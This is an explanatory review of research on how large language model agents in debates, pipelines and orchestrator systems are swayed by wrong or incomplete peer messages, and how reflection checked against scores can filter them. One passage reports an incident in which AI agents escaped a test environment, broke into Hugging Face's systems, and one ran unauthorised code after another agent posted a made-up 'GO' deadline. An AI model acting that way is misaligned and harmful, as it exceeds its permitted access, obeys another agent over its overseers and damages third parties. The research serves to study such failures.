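# Filtering misleading peer messages in LLM multi-agent systems through self-reflection checked against a performance signal

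## How agents exchange reasoning, and how a checked revision works

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An agent is a large language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools or a memory. Several agents that work on one task and read each other's messages form a multi-agent system. Developers use these systems for programming, question answering and research, partly to divide long jobs and partly because a second agent may catch what the first one missed. But an agent that has the correct answer may also switch to a wrong one after reading a false or incomplete message from another agent.

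One remedy checks a model's reflection against a score. The model reviews the record of a failure, writes down what went wrong and proposes a change to an agent's instructions, memory or answer. The system tries the change and keeps it only if the score improves. The score comes from outside the agents' own text, such as from known answers or a program's tests. "Filtering" is a slightly loose name for this, because the misleading message often remains and only the receiving agent's handling of it changes.

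Instructions are a common target for revision because they are easy to rewrite and changing them requires no retraining. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) describes each agent as a model with fixed parameters plus a set of instructions covering its role, its place in the workflow and the project's conventions.

### Debate, pipeline and orchestrator

In multi-agent debate, every agent first answers alone. Each then receives the others' answers and reasoning and is asked to update its own response, and the exchange repeats for a few rounds. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly used three agents and two rounds. In one of their examples, agents count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly found 140 rubies, 280 emeralds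 and 595 gems in total. The other set up the equation wrongly and answered 225. After reading its peer's response, the second agent adopted the correct number of rubies but kept its misreading of the emeralds, and answered 560. It needed another round to reach 595.

The agents settled on the correct answer here, but the procedure does not guarantee that. The prompt asks each agent to use the other agents' answers as additional information but does not indicate which are right. Du and colleagues called their agents "agreeable" and found that prompts encouraging more stubbornness led to longer debates and better final answers.

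*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents the general form of such a discussion as a graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second reads the first one's answers. In each new round, an agent produces its answer after reading the previous round's answers from all the agents with arrows pointing to it. After the last round, a rule such as a majority vote combines the agents' answers into one.

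In a pipeline, each agent works on the previous agent's output, and the last one delivers the result. The smallest version has only a drafter and a reviewer. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this setup for their experiments in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. The drafter sends its draft to the reviewer, which reads it alongside its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or the layout of a database, and then gives the final answer. In their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) write that pipelines are easy to trace because every agent has a definite input and output, but warn that early mistakes cascade through the later steps. The drafter in a plain pipeline also never sees how the reviewer interpreted its text, so it cannot object to a misreading.

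In the third arrangement, an orchestrator splits the task into parts and hands them to workers. Anthropic's research tool, Claude Research, works this way. Willison (2025) quotes the engineers' description of the tool in a blog post, *Anthropic*. According to the post, the lead agent saves its plan to memory so that the plan survives when the conversation grows too long for the model to hold. The post also says that early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple queries, and that the agents distracted one another with too many updates.

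Some of these systems also let agents write lessons into a shared memory. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) gives the workers one memory for carrying out subtasks and the orchestrator another for strategy. These lessons are also messages, but unlike remarks in a debate, they remain after the exchange ends, so a false lesson can reach every worker that later consults the memory.

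### What a message carries, and how it can mislead

A peer message is any text that one agent receives from another. These messages differ a good deal in how much the receiving agent can check. A bare vote gives it the least to check. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), a model sees short lines in which named peers each pick a multiple-choice option without giving reasons. Debate messages contain full reasoning. In *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), agents review each other's solutions step by step and attach a confidence score from 1 to 10 to their criticism.

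A message misleads when its false or missing content pushes the reader towards a worse answer. False content, such as a wrong sum or an invented fact, is the more familiar case. Missing content is harder to notice because every word of the message may be true. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of missing content. The paper presents a program, also called GEPA, that automatically rewrites agents' instructions. One system in the paper answers questions in two searches, and the agent that writes the second query reads a summary of the first search's results. The summary might give the population of a small civil parish when the question is about the whole region. Distrusting the summary would not help the agent, because nothing in it is wrong. The instructions GEPA produced tell the agent to work out what is missing and search for that, in this case the population of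 the Madeira archipelago.

The definition of a misleading message leaves out intent because an honest mistake and a planted one can look identical to the agent reading them. A saboteur can plant text in a message to hijack the agents that read it. Zhou and colleagues observe that research on the resilience of agent teams has concentrated on attacks of this kind and largely overlooked ordinary failures and miscommunication, which they study by giving each agent a fixed probability of producing a random response in every round. Intent does matter for the remedy, because honest mistakes probably recur in patterns that a record of past failures will show, while an attacker who knows the filter can write messages that evade it.

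### Counting the damage and the benefit

A harmful revision is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one after reading peers. A beneficial revision is the reverse, from wrong to correct. Qu and colleagues express both as conditional rates. With *t* for the true answer, *a*₀ for the agent's first answer and *a*₁ for its final one:

harmful revision rate = P(*a*₁ ≠ *t* | *a*₀ = *t*)

beneficial revision rate = P(*a*₁ = *t* | *a*₀ ≠ *t*)

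The two rates cannot simply be subtracted, because the first is a share of the answers that started out correct and the second is a share of those that started out wrong. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 questions right on its own. If 10% of its correct answers turn wrong after it reads its peers' messages, and 30% of its wrong answers turn right, it loses eight correct answers and gains six. Its score falls to 78, even though the beneficial rate is three times the harmful one.

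In a pipeline, the agent that receives a message may never write down a first answer, so there is nothing to compare its later answer with. Gong and colleagues therefore run that agent separately, with its evidence but without the message. They count a question as one the agent can solve alone if it answers correctly in at least two of three such runs.

Any filter must account for the rates of both harmful and beneficial revisions. An agent that ignores its peers avoids harmful revisions but also misses beneficial ones, which leaves little reason to include the peers.

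### From self-critique to a tested change

Reflection is text in which a model diagnoses an earlier attempt and proposes what to change. Two papers from March 2023 set the pattern. In one, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, up to four times. The model receives no outside information, and the method barely improved results on mathematics problems.

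*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added an evaluator. An actor attempts the task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and after a failure a third model reads the record and the score and writes a lesson. The lesson goes into a memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor reads before trying again. Multi-agent debate followed in May 2023, and by November Xu and colleagues had combined exchange between agents with written criticism. The agents in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still use the Reflexion design, with an evaluator and a memory of at most three lessons.

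When Reflexion's evaluator compares an answer with the known correct one, it supplies a performance signal, meaning a score that depends on the task or the world and not only on what the agents wrote. The evaluator scores the attempt but not the lesson drawn from it, so bad lessons enter the memory as easily as good ones and stay until newer entries replace them.

An acceptance test closes that gap by determining whether a proposed change is kept. A fair test uses held-out tasks, which played no part in writing the change, because a rule that a model wrote in response to one failure may fix that failure but have no effect on other tasks, or harm performance on them.

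### The loop on an invented example

Suppose two agents answer questions about a company's stock. The first reads delivery records and sends a summary to the second, which has the inventory sheets and writes the answer. A user asks how many crates the company holds. Using only the sheets, the second agent adds 240 crates in the northern warehouse to 170 in the southern one and gets 410. It then reads the summary, which puts the stock at 240 crates and leaves out that the delivery records covered only the north. The second agent changes its answer to 240, a harmful revision caused by a message that was incomplete but not intended to mislead.

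A reflecting model now receives the question, both agents' text and the correct answer. It concludes that the second agent relied on the summary over its own evidence, and it proposes a rule that would have prevented the error: ignore the summary whenever the sheets contain a figure.

The system runs the team on 40 held-out questions, once with the old instructions and once with the new rule. Without summaries, the second agent would answer 24 correctly. Under the old instructions, the summaries lead it to get 5 of those 24 wrong and 8 of the other 16 right, for a score of 27. Under the new rule, they lead it to get only 1 of the 24 wrong but only 2 of the 16 right, for a score of 25, so the system discards the rule.

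On the next attempt, the model writes a narrower rule: when another agent's figure differs from yours, check that both cover the same sites and dates before you change your answer. With this rule, the summaries lead the agent to change 2 right answers to wrong ones, and they still help it fix 8 wrong answers. The score is 30, and the rule goes into the agent's instructions.

Both rules sound sensible. A text-only judge, which reads the agents' text but has no performance signal, could easily have preferred the first because it addresses the failure so directly. A lead of three questions in forty might be luck, and acceptance tests differ in how they guard against that. Once the 40 questions have helped to choose the winning rule, they no longer give an unbiased estimate of how good it is. Agrawal and colleagues therefore divide their tasks into three sets, one for writing changes, one for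 choosing among them and one for the final measurement.

### Where the check can stand

In the stock example, the check happens before deployment. The developers test instructions on tasks with known answers, then use the ones they keep on new questions whose answers are unknown. This requires graded tasks that resemble the future ones. It also takes a lot of computing, because each comparison means running the whole team many times. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs depending on the benchmark, mostly to score candidate instructions rather than to find out what to change.

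The check can also run during a task to judge a particular answer or memory entry, provided something can give feedback on the candidate while the work is going on. This is easiest with software, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Chen and colleagues use a code repository's tests. In a cooperative cooking game, they use a simulator that calculates the smallest number of steps to the next delivery of a dish, and they keep a new memory entry only if the measured result improves. GEPA can also run during a task. Agrawal and colleagues used it to write small routines for specialised processors, with the rewriting based on compiler errors and measured performance. They held out no tasks because the aim was to solve those tasks, not to learn a rule for others.

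Some checks seem to be of the second kind but belong to the first. On a set of encyclopedia questions, Shinn and colleagues told the Reflexion agent after each attempt whether its answer matched the correct one. This works in an experiment, but a user with a new question has no correct answer to compare against, and wouldn't need to ask the agent if they did. Reflexion's programming version falls between the two kinds. The computer runs the code against tests, but the model writes those tests itself, so the expected results may be wrong if it misunderstood the problem.

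Checking a candidate during a task also requires that trying it does no harm. A system can run a patch in a copy of the repository and then delete the copy, but it cannot safely test an email by sending it. Sometimes the text alone is enough to establish correctness, as in Chen and colleagues' example of a fully checkable proof. Many questions allow neither kind of check. A forecast of next year's grain prices, for example, cannot be tested today. Instructions that did well on past forecasts may help, but an agent cannot use them to tell whether the message it has just received is right.

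## How a wrong message overturns a correct answer and spreads

Gong and colleagues found that reviewers shown a draft often gave up correct answers they could reach alone. This contradicts an assumption behind many pipelines, that a good draft should help the reviewer and a bad one should do no harm because the reviewer can fall back on its own evidence. The assumption resembles a result in decision theory, that extra information cannot hurt someone who is free to ignore it.

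### One reader and one message

The experiments kept the reviewer's task and evidence fixed and changed only the message. Five models acted as the reviewer on five benchmarks, one of database queries and four of questions about supplied passages. In the main runs, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the drafts.

Across the 25 pairings of reviewer and benchmark, the reviewer could solve the question alone in 2,667 cases. When shown the draft, the reviewers got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong. This rate ranged from 1.5%, when GPT-4o mini answered one of the sets of passage questions, to 32%, when Kimi K2.6 wrote database queries.

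These rates understate the harm a wrong draft does, because they also count questions where the draft was right. Gong and colleagues separately report results for 92 database questions where GPT-4o mini reviewed a wrong draft. The model answered 17 correctly without the draft and only 6 with it, so the wrong drafts overturned about two-thirds of its correct answers. That share is based on only 17 answers, and the damage was milder elsewhere. On 100 encyclopedia questions with wrong drafts, the same model answered correctly despite the error 37 times and gave up an answer it could have reached alone 23 times.

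The reviewers mostly copied the draft's mistake. Gong and colleagues audited 82 overturned answers from the question-answering tasks. In 77 of them (94%), the reviewer had switched to the draft's wrong answer. If the message had merely confused the reviewers, their errors would have been more varied.

To check that the message's content was responsible, the team rewrote drafts to reach the opposite conclusion while keeping their citations and step-by-step format. In all 11 pairings tested, accuracy fell when they made right conclusions wrong and rose when they made wrong ones right. Changing only the final answer and the one sentence that stated the conclusion had a clear effect in four of nine pairings. A conclusion alone can therefore be enough to sway a reviewer, but supporting reasoning strengthens its effect.

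Relabelling the draft as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, so deference to a teammate does not fit the results. A second chance to change answers does not explain the reviewers' losses alone either. When GPT-4o mini rechecked its database queries, it lost 17 correct answers with the draft in view and 2 without it. Letting the reviewer answer before it saw the draft did not protect its correct answers.

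In 60 overturned cases from the two stronger models, annotators found that the reviewers typically cited the relevant evidence in their written reasoning but still gave the draft's answer. Instructing the reviewers to put the evidence first did not help. The usual advice to give each agent its own sources is therefore sound but insufficient, because an agent can read the right source and still follow the wrong message.

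On questions where the researchers knew the draft was wrong, hiding it recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy by 10.9 percentage points for database queries and by 6.7 and 1.7 points for two sets of passage questions. But hiding every draft lowered accuracy on all three, by 1.3, 7.7 and 21.8 points, with the largest loss where most of the drafts were correct.

### Several peers who agree

The messages that reach an agent in a debate may agree with each other. Qu and colleagues studied agreement on its own by showing models bare votes from six simulated peers. Four small open models released in 2024 answered 2,500 questions from seven datasets. In the baseline condition, three peers chose the correct answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six agreed on either the correct answer or a wrong one.

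| Model | Harmful revision, split peers | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, split peers | Beneficial revision, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

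Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer raised harmful revision by 47.3 points, while peers who unanimously gave the correct answer raised beneficial revision by only 18.8 points.

That conclusion needs some care because the split condition already pulls models towards the correct answer, which has three supporters while no wrong answer has more than one. This leaves more room for wrong peers to do damage and less room for correct peers to help. If we compare only the two unanimous conditions, the gap shrinks to 62.9% against 51.5%. The authors also point out that the questions differ in difficulty. A model that got a question wrong at first probably found it hard, and a bare vote doesn't help it work out the answer.

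The models also differ so much that the average describes none of them well. Qwen2.5 followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. Gemma 2 rarely changed its answer in either case, which preserved its correct answers but left nearly all its mistakes uncorrected.

Titles had a smaller effect. When the peers were split and one of them had a title such as "team leader", harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 20.6% and beneficial revision fell from 32.7% to 30.4%. In another test, the peers with titles backed one answer and the rest backed another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the models moved to their answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was correct and 28 points more often when it was wrong, so the effect of titles barely depended on whether the answer was right.

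Agreement can also make a group's errors more uniform. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers moved to it, compared with 20.7% that moved to the corresponding option in the split condition. This matters for any system that ends with a majority vote, because identical mistakes add up while scattered ones tend to cancel out. These moves count as neither harmful nor beneficial revision, since the answer is wrong both before and after.

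### Helpful and harmful advice

Newer models working on longer tasks are also open to influence. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used a package manager as a message board. One of them reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a made-up six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the unauthorised code.

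The paper's experiments are more controlled. Six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, each worked with an adviser that already knew the best move. The adviser was GPT-5, and it tried either to help the model or to mislead it. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, choose the best offer among online listings that included a scam, and pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw.

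Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Malicious advice lowered this by 40.6 points and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Much of this difference, which resembles the imbalance that Qu and colleagues found, comes from the starting point, because a model that solves 71% of tasks can lose 71 points but gain only 29. Helpful advice produced about 69% of the possible gain and malicious advice about 57% of the possible loss, so by this measure the models were, if anything, slightly easier to help than to mislead.

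The damage also depended heavily on the task. Bad advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 75 points when it was navigating websites but only 10 when it was choosing code changes. There were four website tasks and ten of every other kind, so figures for single models are rough.

Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. The researchers infer that the models can judge advice but tend to trust it without doing so. Averages cannot show that a model rated a particular suggestion as bad and then followed it. Still, the result is consistent with the behavior of the reviewers who cited the right evidence and then copied the wrong draft. In both cases, the models often had the information they needed to reject the message.

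### An error travelling down a chain

In a longer pipeline, a false statement may also change form as agents pass it on. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed errors through a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text.

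In one example, the researcher agent reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion when the true figure was $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and the writer attributes the rising costs to supply chain trouble. The reviewer has no filings to check against and finds the analysis sound. Correcting the first number at this point would not correct the growth rate or the explanation based on it.

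Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors of this kind in the researcher's output across 140 questions, mostly by changing amounts of money by 15% to 40%. After each stage, GPT-4o read the text for suspicious claims without knowing the right figures, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values. GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. The program's detection rate fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Both rates fell most at the first handoff, when raw figures became calculations.

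By the end, neither method had detected 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar describe these as surviving undetected, but a planted figure would also go undetected if the writer left it out. In a later run without any checks, about 39% of the planted errors were missing from the final report, so some of the 82 may have been missing too.

### Testing the snowball model

The paper turns this process into a model with four states. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. At each of the three handoffs it has some chance of escaping a check. Singh and Pawar estimated these chances at 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and multiplied them to get the share of errors that should survive the whole chain:

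0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The model therefore predicts that 10.6% of errors survive. It uses escape rates from a pipeline of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents in which a program checked the numbers at every handoff and passed corrections on. In that pipeline, 16.2% of the errors were still in the final report, so the prediction is too low. The 23.7% of errors that escaped detection is a less fair comparison because it comes from a pipeline of GPT-4o mini agents with no checks between them.

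Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to figures that the program missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them, but their results point to a more basic problem. Multiplying the rates works only if each rate describes the errors that got past the earlier checks. The first check caught 75.4% of all errors and the three together caught 76.9%, so the second and third caught almost nothing more. About 94% of the errors that escaped the first check also escaped the other two, whereas 43% would have under the model.

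Some errors are hard to detect with this kind of check at any stage, and repeating the check does not help. Overall, 23.1% passed all three checks. This is close to the 23.7% from the other experiment, but the match is probably a coincidence because the two figures measure different things in different pipelines.

The practical advice to check early is better supported than the formula. Without any checks, 60.7% of the errors reached the final report, compared with 16.2% when the program checked every handoff. A single check at the end left 58.4%, but that comparison is unfair because no agent remained to act on what the final check found. The early checks also used reference values, so their results are evidence of what an outside signal can do, not of what the agents would have caught by reading each other's messages more carefully.

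### Chains in which errors shrink

Responses can become better supported as they pass along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each response into single claims and used reference facts and a model's judgement to score how poorly the claims were supported, from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

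The authors also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims and weakened another 19.4%, which brought them closer to the facts. They passed on 21.3% that were still as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. They deleted 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases they damaged or needlessly removed something true. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents, so part of the improvement came from saying less.

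Some of the improvement also came from changing models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for first agents, and Llama 3 70B's is identical to the average for third agents, so the models apparently always wrote in the same order, with the best-scoring model last. In a separate test that varied the order, the final score when GPT-5.3 wrote last was 0.326 or 0.338, still well below the 0.417 that GPT-5.3 got when it wrote alone. Reading earlier drafts seems to have helped, but less than the headline result implies.

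Later agents in the financial chain had less to check a message against than those in the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, where every agent saw the original question and all the earlier responses, and the topics were ones that a model learns about in training. A model that knows how photosynthesis works can spot a mistake in a paragraph about it, but it is much less likely to know whether a company's costs were $63.1 billion or $71.2 billion, since both are plausible. The financial agents also never saw the text from which the error came. Repair probably depends less on the number of agents than on whether a later one has some independent way to notice the mistake. Singh and Pawar also planted the errors in the financial chain, whereas the other chains mostly dealt with mistakes that the models made themselves.

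### A correct answer with a false record behind it

Agents may also keep a shared record for later tasks, and judging messages only by their effect on the current answer can miss errors in it. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it an off-query failure when the answer is right but the record is wrong. The error does no damage yet because the current question does not touch it. For example, a disaster team might correctly answer a question about the north side of a town while its notes still contain a false report about the east side.

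One benchmark tests groups of agents on healthcare and disaster response. Each agent holds some private information and can read shared notes. One agent's private information is misleading, and the notes also contain false facts. The benchmark measures whether the group identifies the unreliable agent, produces an accurate shared record, and answers the question correctly. Averaged over seven models and three sets of tasks, groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, scored 43.1% on the accuracy of the shared record, and identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time.

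The record score also drops when facts go missing, so a low score does not mean that most of the record is false. When GPT-4o was tested on one set of healthcare cases, it scored 88.2% with complete, reliable information. Dividing the same information among agents, with nothing false added, lowered the score to 58.0% because the agents failed to pass some facts on. Adding false material lowered it to 27.3%, which was only a slightly larger drop.

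Wan and colleagues examined the agents' explanations to find out how groups could answer correctly with such poor records, and found that correct answers mostly did not use the false facts. False facts appeared in only 14% to 19% of the explanations for correct answers, compared with 61% to 72% of those for wrong ones.

The researchers next tested what happens when a later task uses the misleading facts left in the record. They took 100 healthcare cases in which the group had answered correctly but left such facts behind, and asked for a broader plan covering the diagnosis, the alternatives and the next steps. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one that a model wrote from the reliable record. Some of these disagreements may not come from the misleading facts, since two plans written from the same record can also differ. As the team repaired corrupted records step by step, later answers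 generally became more accurate.

A remedy that relies on scoring the final answer can miss changes in the reliability of the shared record. Wan and colleagues tested a procedure that checks shared facts against trusted private information and rebuilds the record before any agent answers. With GPT-5 on one healthcare dataset, it raised the record score from 33.2% to 78.7%, but correct answers rose only from 86.2% to 88.9%. A developer looking only at the answers could have discarded a change that made the record far more reliable. A change could also fill a shared memory with falsehoods and still pass, as long as the test questions did not draw on them.

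### When discussion repairs a group's errors

To test whether discussion itself helps, an experiment has to separate it from voting, because two agents can outvote a misinformed third without any discussion. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to some of three agents, none of which intended to deceive the others, and let them debate. They compared this with a majority vote over three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of false passages.

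A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and task, while irrelevant text usually lowered it by 6 points at most. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer, and these passages were more misleading than average.

With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than voting without debate. On moral questions it was worse for all three models in the study, by 7 to 12 points when the debate ended in a vote. The two well-informed agents would have won the vote without debate, but the misinformed one sometimes persuaded them during it.

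The misinformed agent disagreed with its peers far more often than other agents did, which gave them more occasions to switch to its answer. When an agent without the passage disagreed with the misinformed agent, it adopted that agent's answer no more often than it adopted the answer of any other dissenting peer. The misinformed agent's place in the speaking order also mattered.

The results reversed when two or all three agents had read the false passage. Debate then beat the silent vote by up to 24 points, or up to 29 when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's decision. Two of the models improved on every task, but the third, Llama 3.3 70B, improved only in some conditions and stayed below the vote on everyday reasoning questions.

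A group can recover even when every member has read the same false passage, possibly because reading it does not always lead an agent to the intended wrong answer. In debates with one misinformed agent, that agent gave the intended wrong answer in the first round only 30% to 64% of the time. A group of misinformed agents may therefore still contain some doubt or a correct answer, which can spread through discussion. A majority vote, by contrast, discards any minority answer, including a correct one.

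Becker and colleagues also found a case in which true information spread more effectively than false information. On the everyday reasoning questions, giving one agent a true and relevant passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the damage of misinforming all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed no such difference there. This result is in tension with the claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct. One likely reason is that these agents could explain their answers, which gives a mistaken agent reasons to reconsider, while the simulated peers of Qu and colleagues only named an option.

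Even a message with the wrong conclusion can help. In one of Gong and colleagues' experiments, Kimi K2.6 drafted answers to multi-step reasoning questions for a reviewer. On 18 questions that the reviewer could solve alone, Kimi's wrong drafts lowered the reviewer's score by 22.8 points. On 69 that it could not solve alone, they raised its score by 19.1 points. In most of the cases where a wrong draft helped, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the reviewer picked it out. A filter that deleted every draft with a wrong conclusion would have removed this help as well as the harm.

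## Why reflection alone is a weak filter

To filter out misleading peer messages and keep the helpful ones, an agent can be asked to look back over the exchange and return to its own answer if it notices that a message led it astray. This needs no known answers or tests, so developers could use it on any question. But it works only if the agent can judge its own answers well, and experiments since 2023 have given reasons to doubt that.

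### Reviewing an answer without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested this ability without any peers. A model answered a question, criticised its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the known answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right, as earlier papers had done. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

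| Model and questions | First answer correct | After review, known answer decides when to stop | After two rounds of review, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The known answers helped because the model never reviewed answers that were already correct, so it could not change them to wrong ones. The common-sense questions are multiple choice, so even random guessing would have fixed some of the wrong answers.

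The fall to 41.8% is probably not typical. Huang and colleagues suggest that the review prompt pushed GPT-3.5 towards another option because the wrong options in that set often look relevant. With three other prompts, GPT-4 Turbo lost only 0.5 to 3 points over two rounds, or one to six questions out of 200. The evidence that review brought no gain is stronger than the evidence that it reliably does damage.

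Some earlier gains attributed to review also came from the wording of the instructions. On a constrained writing task from the Self-Refine paper, the review prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description into the original prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and review lowered the score to 75.1.

Training can make review more useful. In *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, Yuan and Xie (2025) trained one copy of a small model to answer and revise, and another to criticise. Both copies first learned to imitate feedback and revisions from a more capable model. Yuan and Xie then checked results against known answers and trained the copies to favour the answers and criticisms that led to correct results.

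The trained pair worked without known answers, although its training depended on an outside signal. On 500 difficult mathematics problems, the version based on Ministral 8B got 58.2% right at first and 63.2% in a majority vote over its first answer and four revisions. A vote over five independent answers reached only 59.2%, so most of the gain came from the revisions. The other two models gained 2.6 and 1.6 points. Before training, the same procedure had lowered accuracy for all three models on all four sets of problems.

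Some newer models can benefit from review without special training. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, asked four Gemini models to list the main claims behind a draft, rate their confidence in each, and recheck the least certain ones. The models were told to revise only if they found a concrete contradiction or error. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, accuracy rose for all four, from 9.4% to 14.4% for the weakest and from 45.6% to 46.6% for the strongest. The strongest model gained more on financial questions answered from memory, where its accuracy rose from 44.6% to 52.5%.

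The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping for current models, at least when the review is this specific. But *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) still lists declines after self-correction among the puzzling behaviors of systems that pass work through several stages.

### Reflecting after reading the group

Qu and colleagues tested reflection in models that had already seen their peers' answers. They extended their voting experiment with a prompt that asked the models to reflect on the whole conversation, consider whether the peers should influence them, and keep or change their answer.

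Reflection lowered harmful revision from 63.9% to 41.2% when all six peers were wrong, but it also lowered beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4% when all six were right. Both rates fell by a little over a third, so undoing a third of all changes at random would have had nearly the same effect. The starting rates are slightly higher than those in the earlier table because they include runs in which one peer had a title.

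Reflection looks somewhat more selective when individual answers are tracked across revisions. Models returned to their first answer after 47.9% of harmful revisions and 29.8% of beneficial ones. So they could partly distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones, but they left more than half of the harmful ones in place. The difference was smallest when all the peers were wrong, with models reversing 41.1% of harmful revisions and 33.4% of beneficial ones.

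Asking the models to reason step by step from the start had a similar tradeoff. When all the peers were wrong, harmful revision fell to 36.5%. But when all the peers were right, the models kept 50.3% of their wrong first answers, up from 27.4%. Qu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning stays in the conversation and gives the model a reason to keep its answer, whether right or wrong.

### Filtering as a test of self-knowledge

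Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, offers a general explanation for this pattern. Suppose an agent has changed its answer and a filter must decide whether to undo the change. If the first answer was right, the change was harmful. If the first answer was wrong, the change did no harm. Asking whether a revision is harmful is therefore the same as asking whether the agent was right to begin with:

for any revision with *a*₁ ≠ *a*₀: the revision is harmful if and only if *a*₀ = *t*

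A filter may use the agent's confidence, its wording or its internal activity, but these signals help only as far as they separate right first answers from wrong ones. Hu calls the ability to make this separation self-knowledge. The argument is nearly true by definition, but it is useful because it replaces an open-ended search for filters with one quantity researchers can measure.

The match is less exact for beneficial revisions. Hu's formula counts every revision that is not harmful as beneficial, including changes from one wrong answer to another. Undoing those changes does not lower accuracy, so a filter may do slightly less damage in practice than Hu's measurements imply.

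In the experiments, a model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. It then saw a count of its peers' votes, which Hu had arranged to disagree with its answer, and answered again. Some versions added the peers' average confidence, but none included an argument. Hu measured self-knowledge with AUROC, which here is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

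Across six model families, the best signals had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89, averaging about 0.72. Under the assumptions Hu uses in a later simulation, a filter with an AUROC of 0.64 would block about 60% of harmful revisions and 40% of beneficial ones. A filter with an AUROC of 0.89 would block about 81% of harmful revisions and 19% of beneficial ones.

In the earlier example, peer messages turn eight of an agent's correct answers wrong and six of its wrong answers right, which lowers its score from 80 to 78. A perfect filter would raise the score to 86. The stronger filter would raise it to about 83.3, so an imperfect filter can be worth having. But the weaker filter, at the lower end of Hu's range, would raise it only to about 80.4, hardly better than ignoring the peers.

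### The filters that Hu tried

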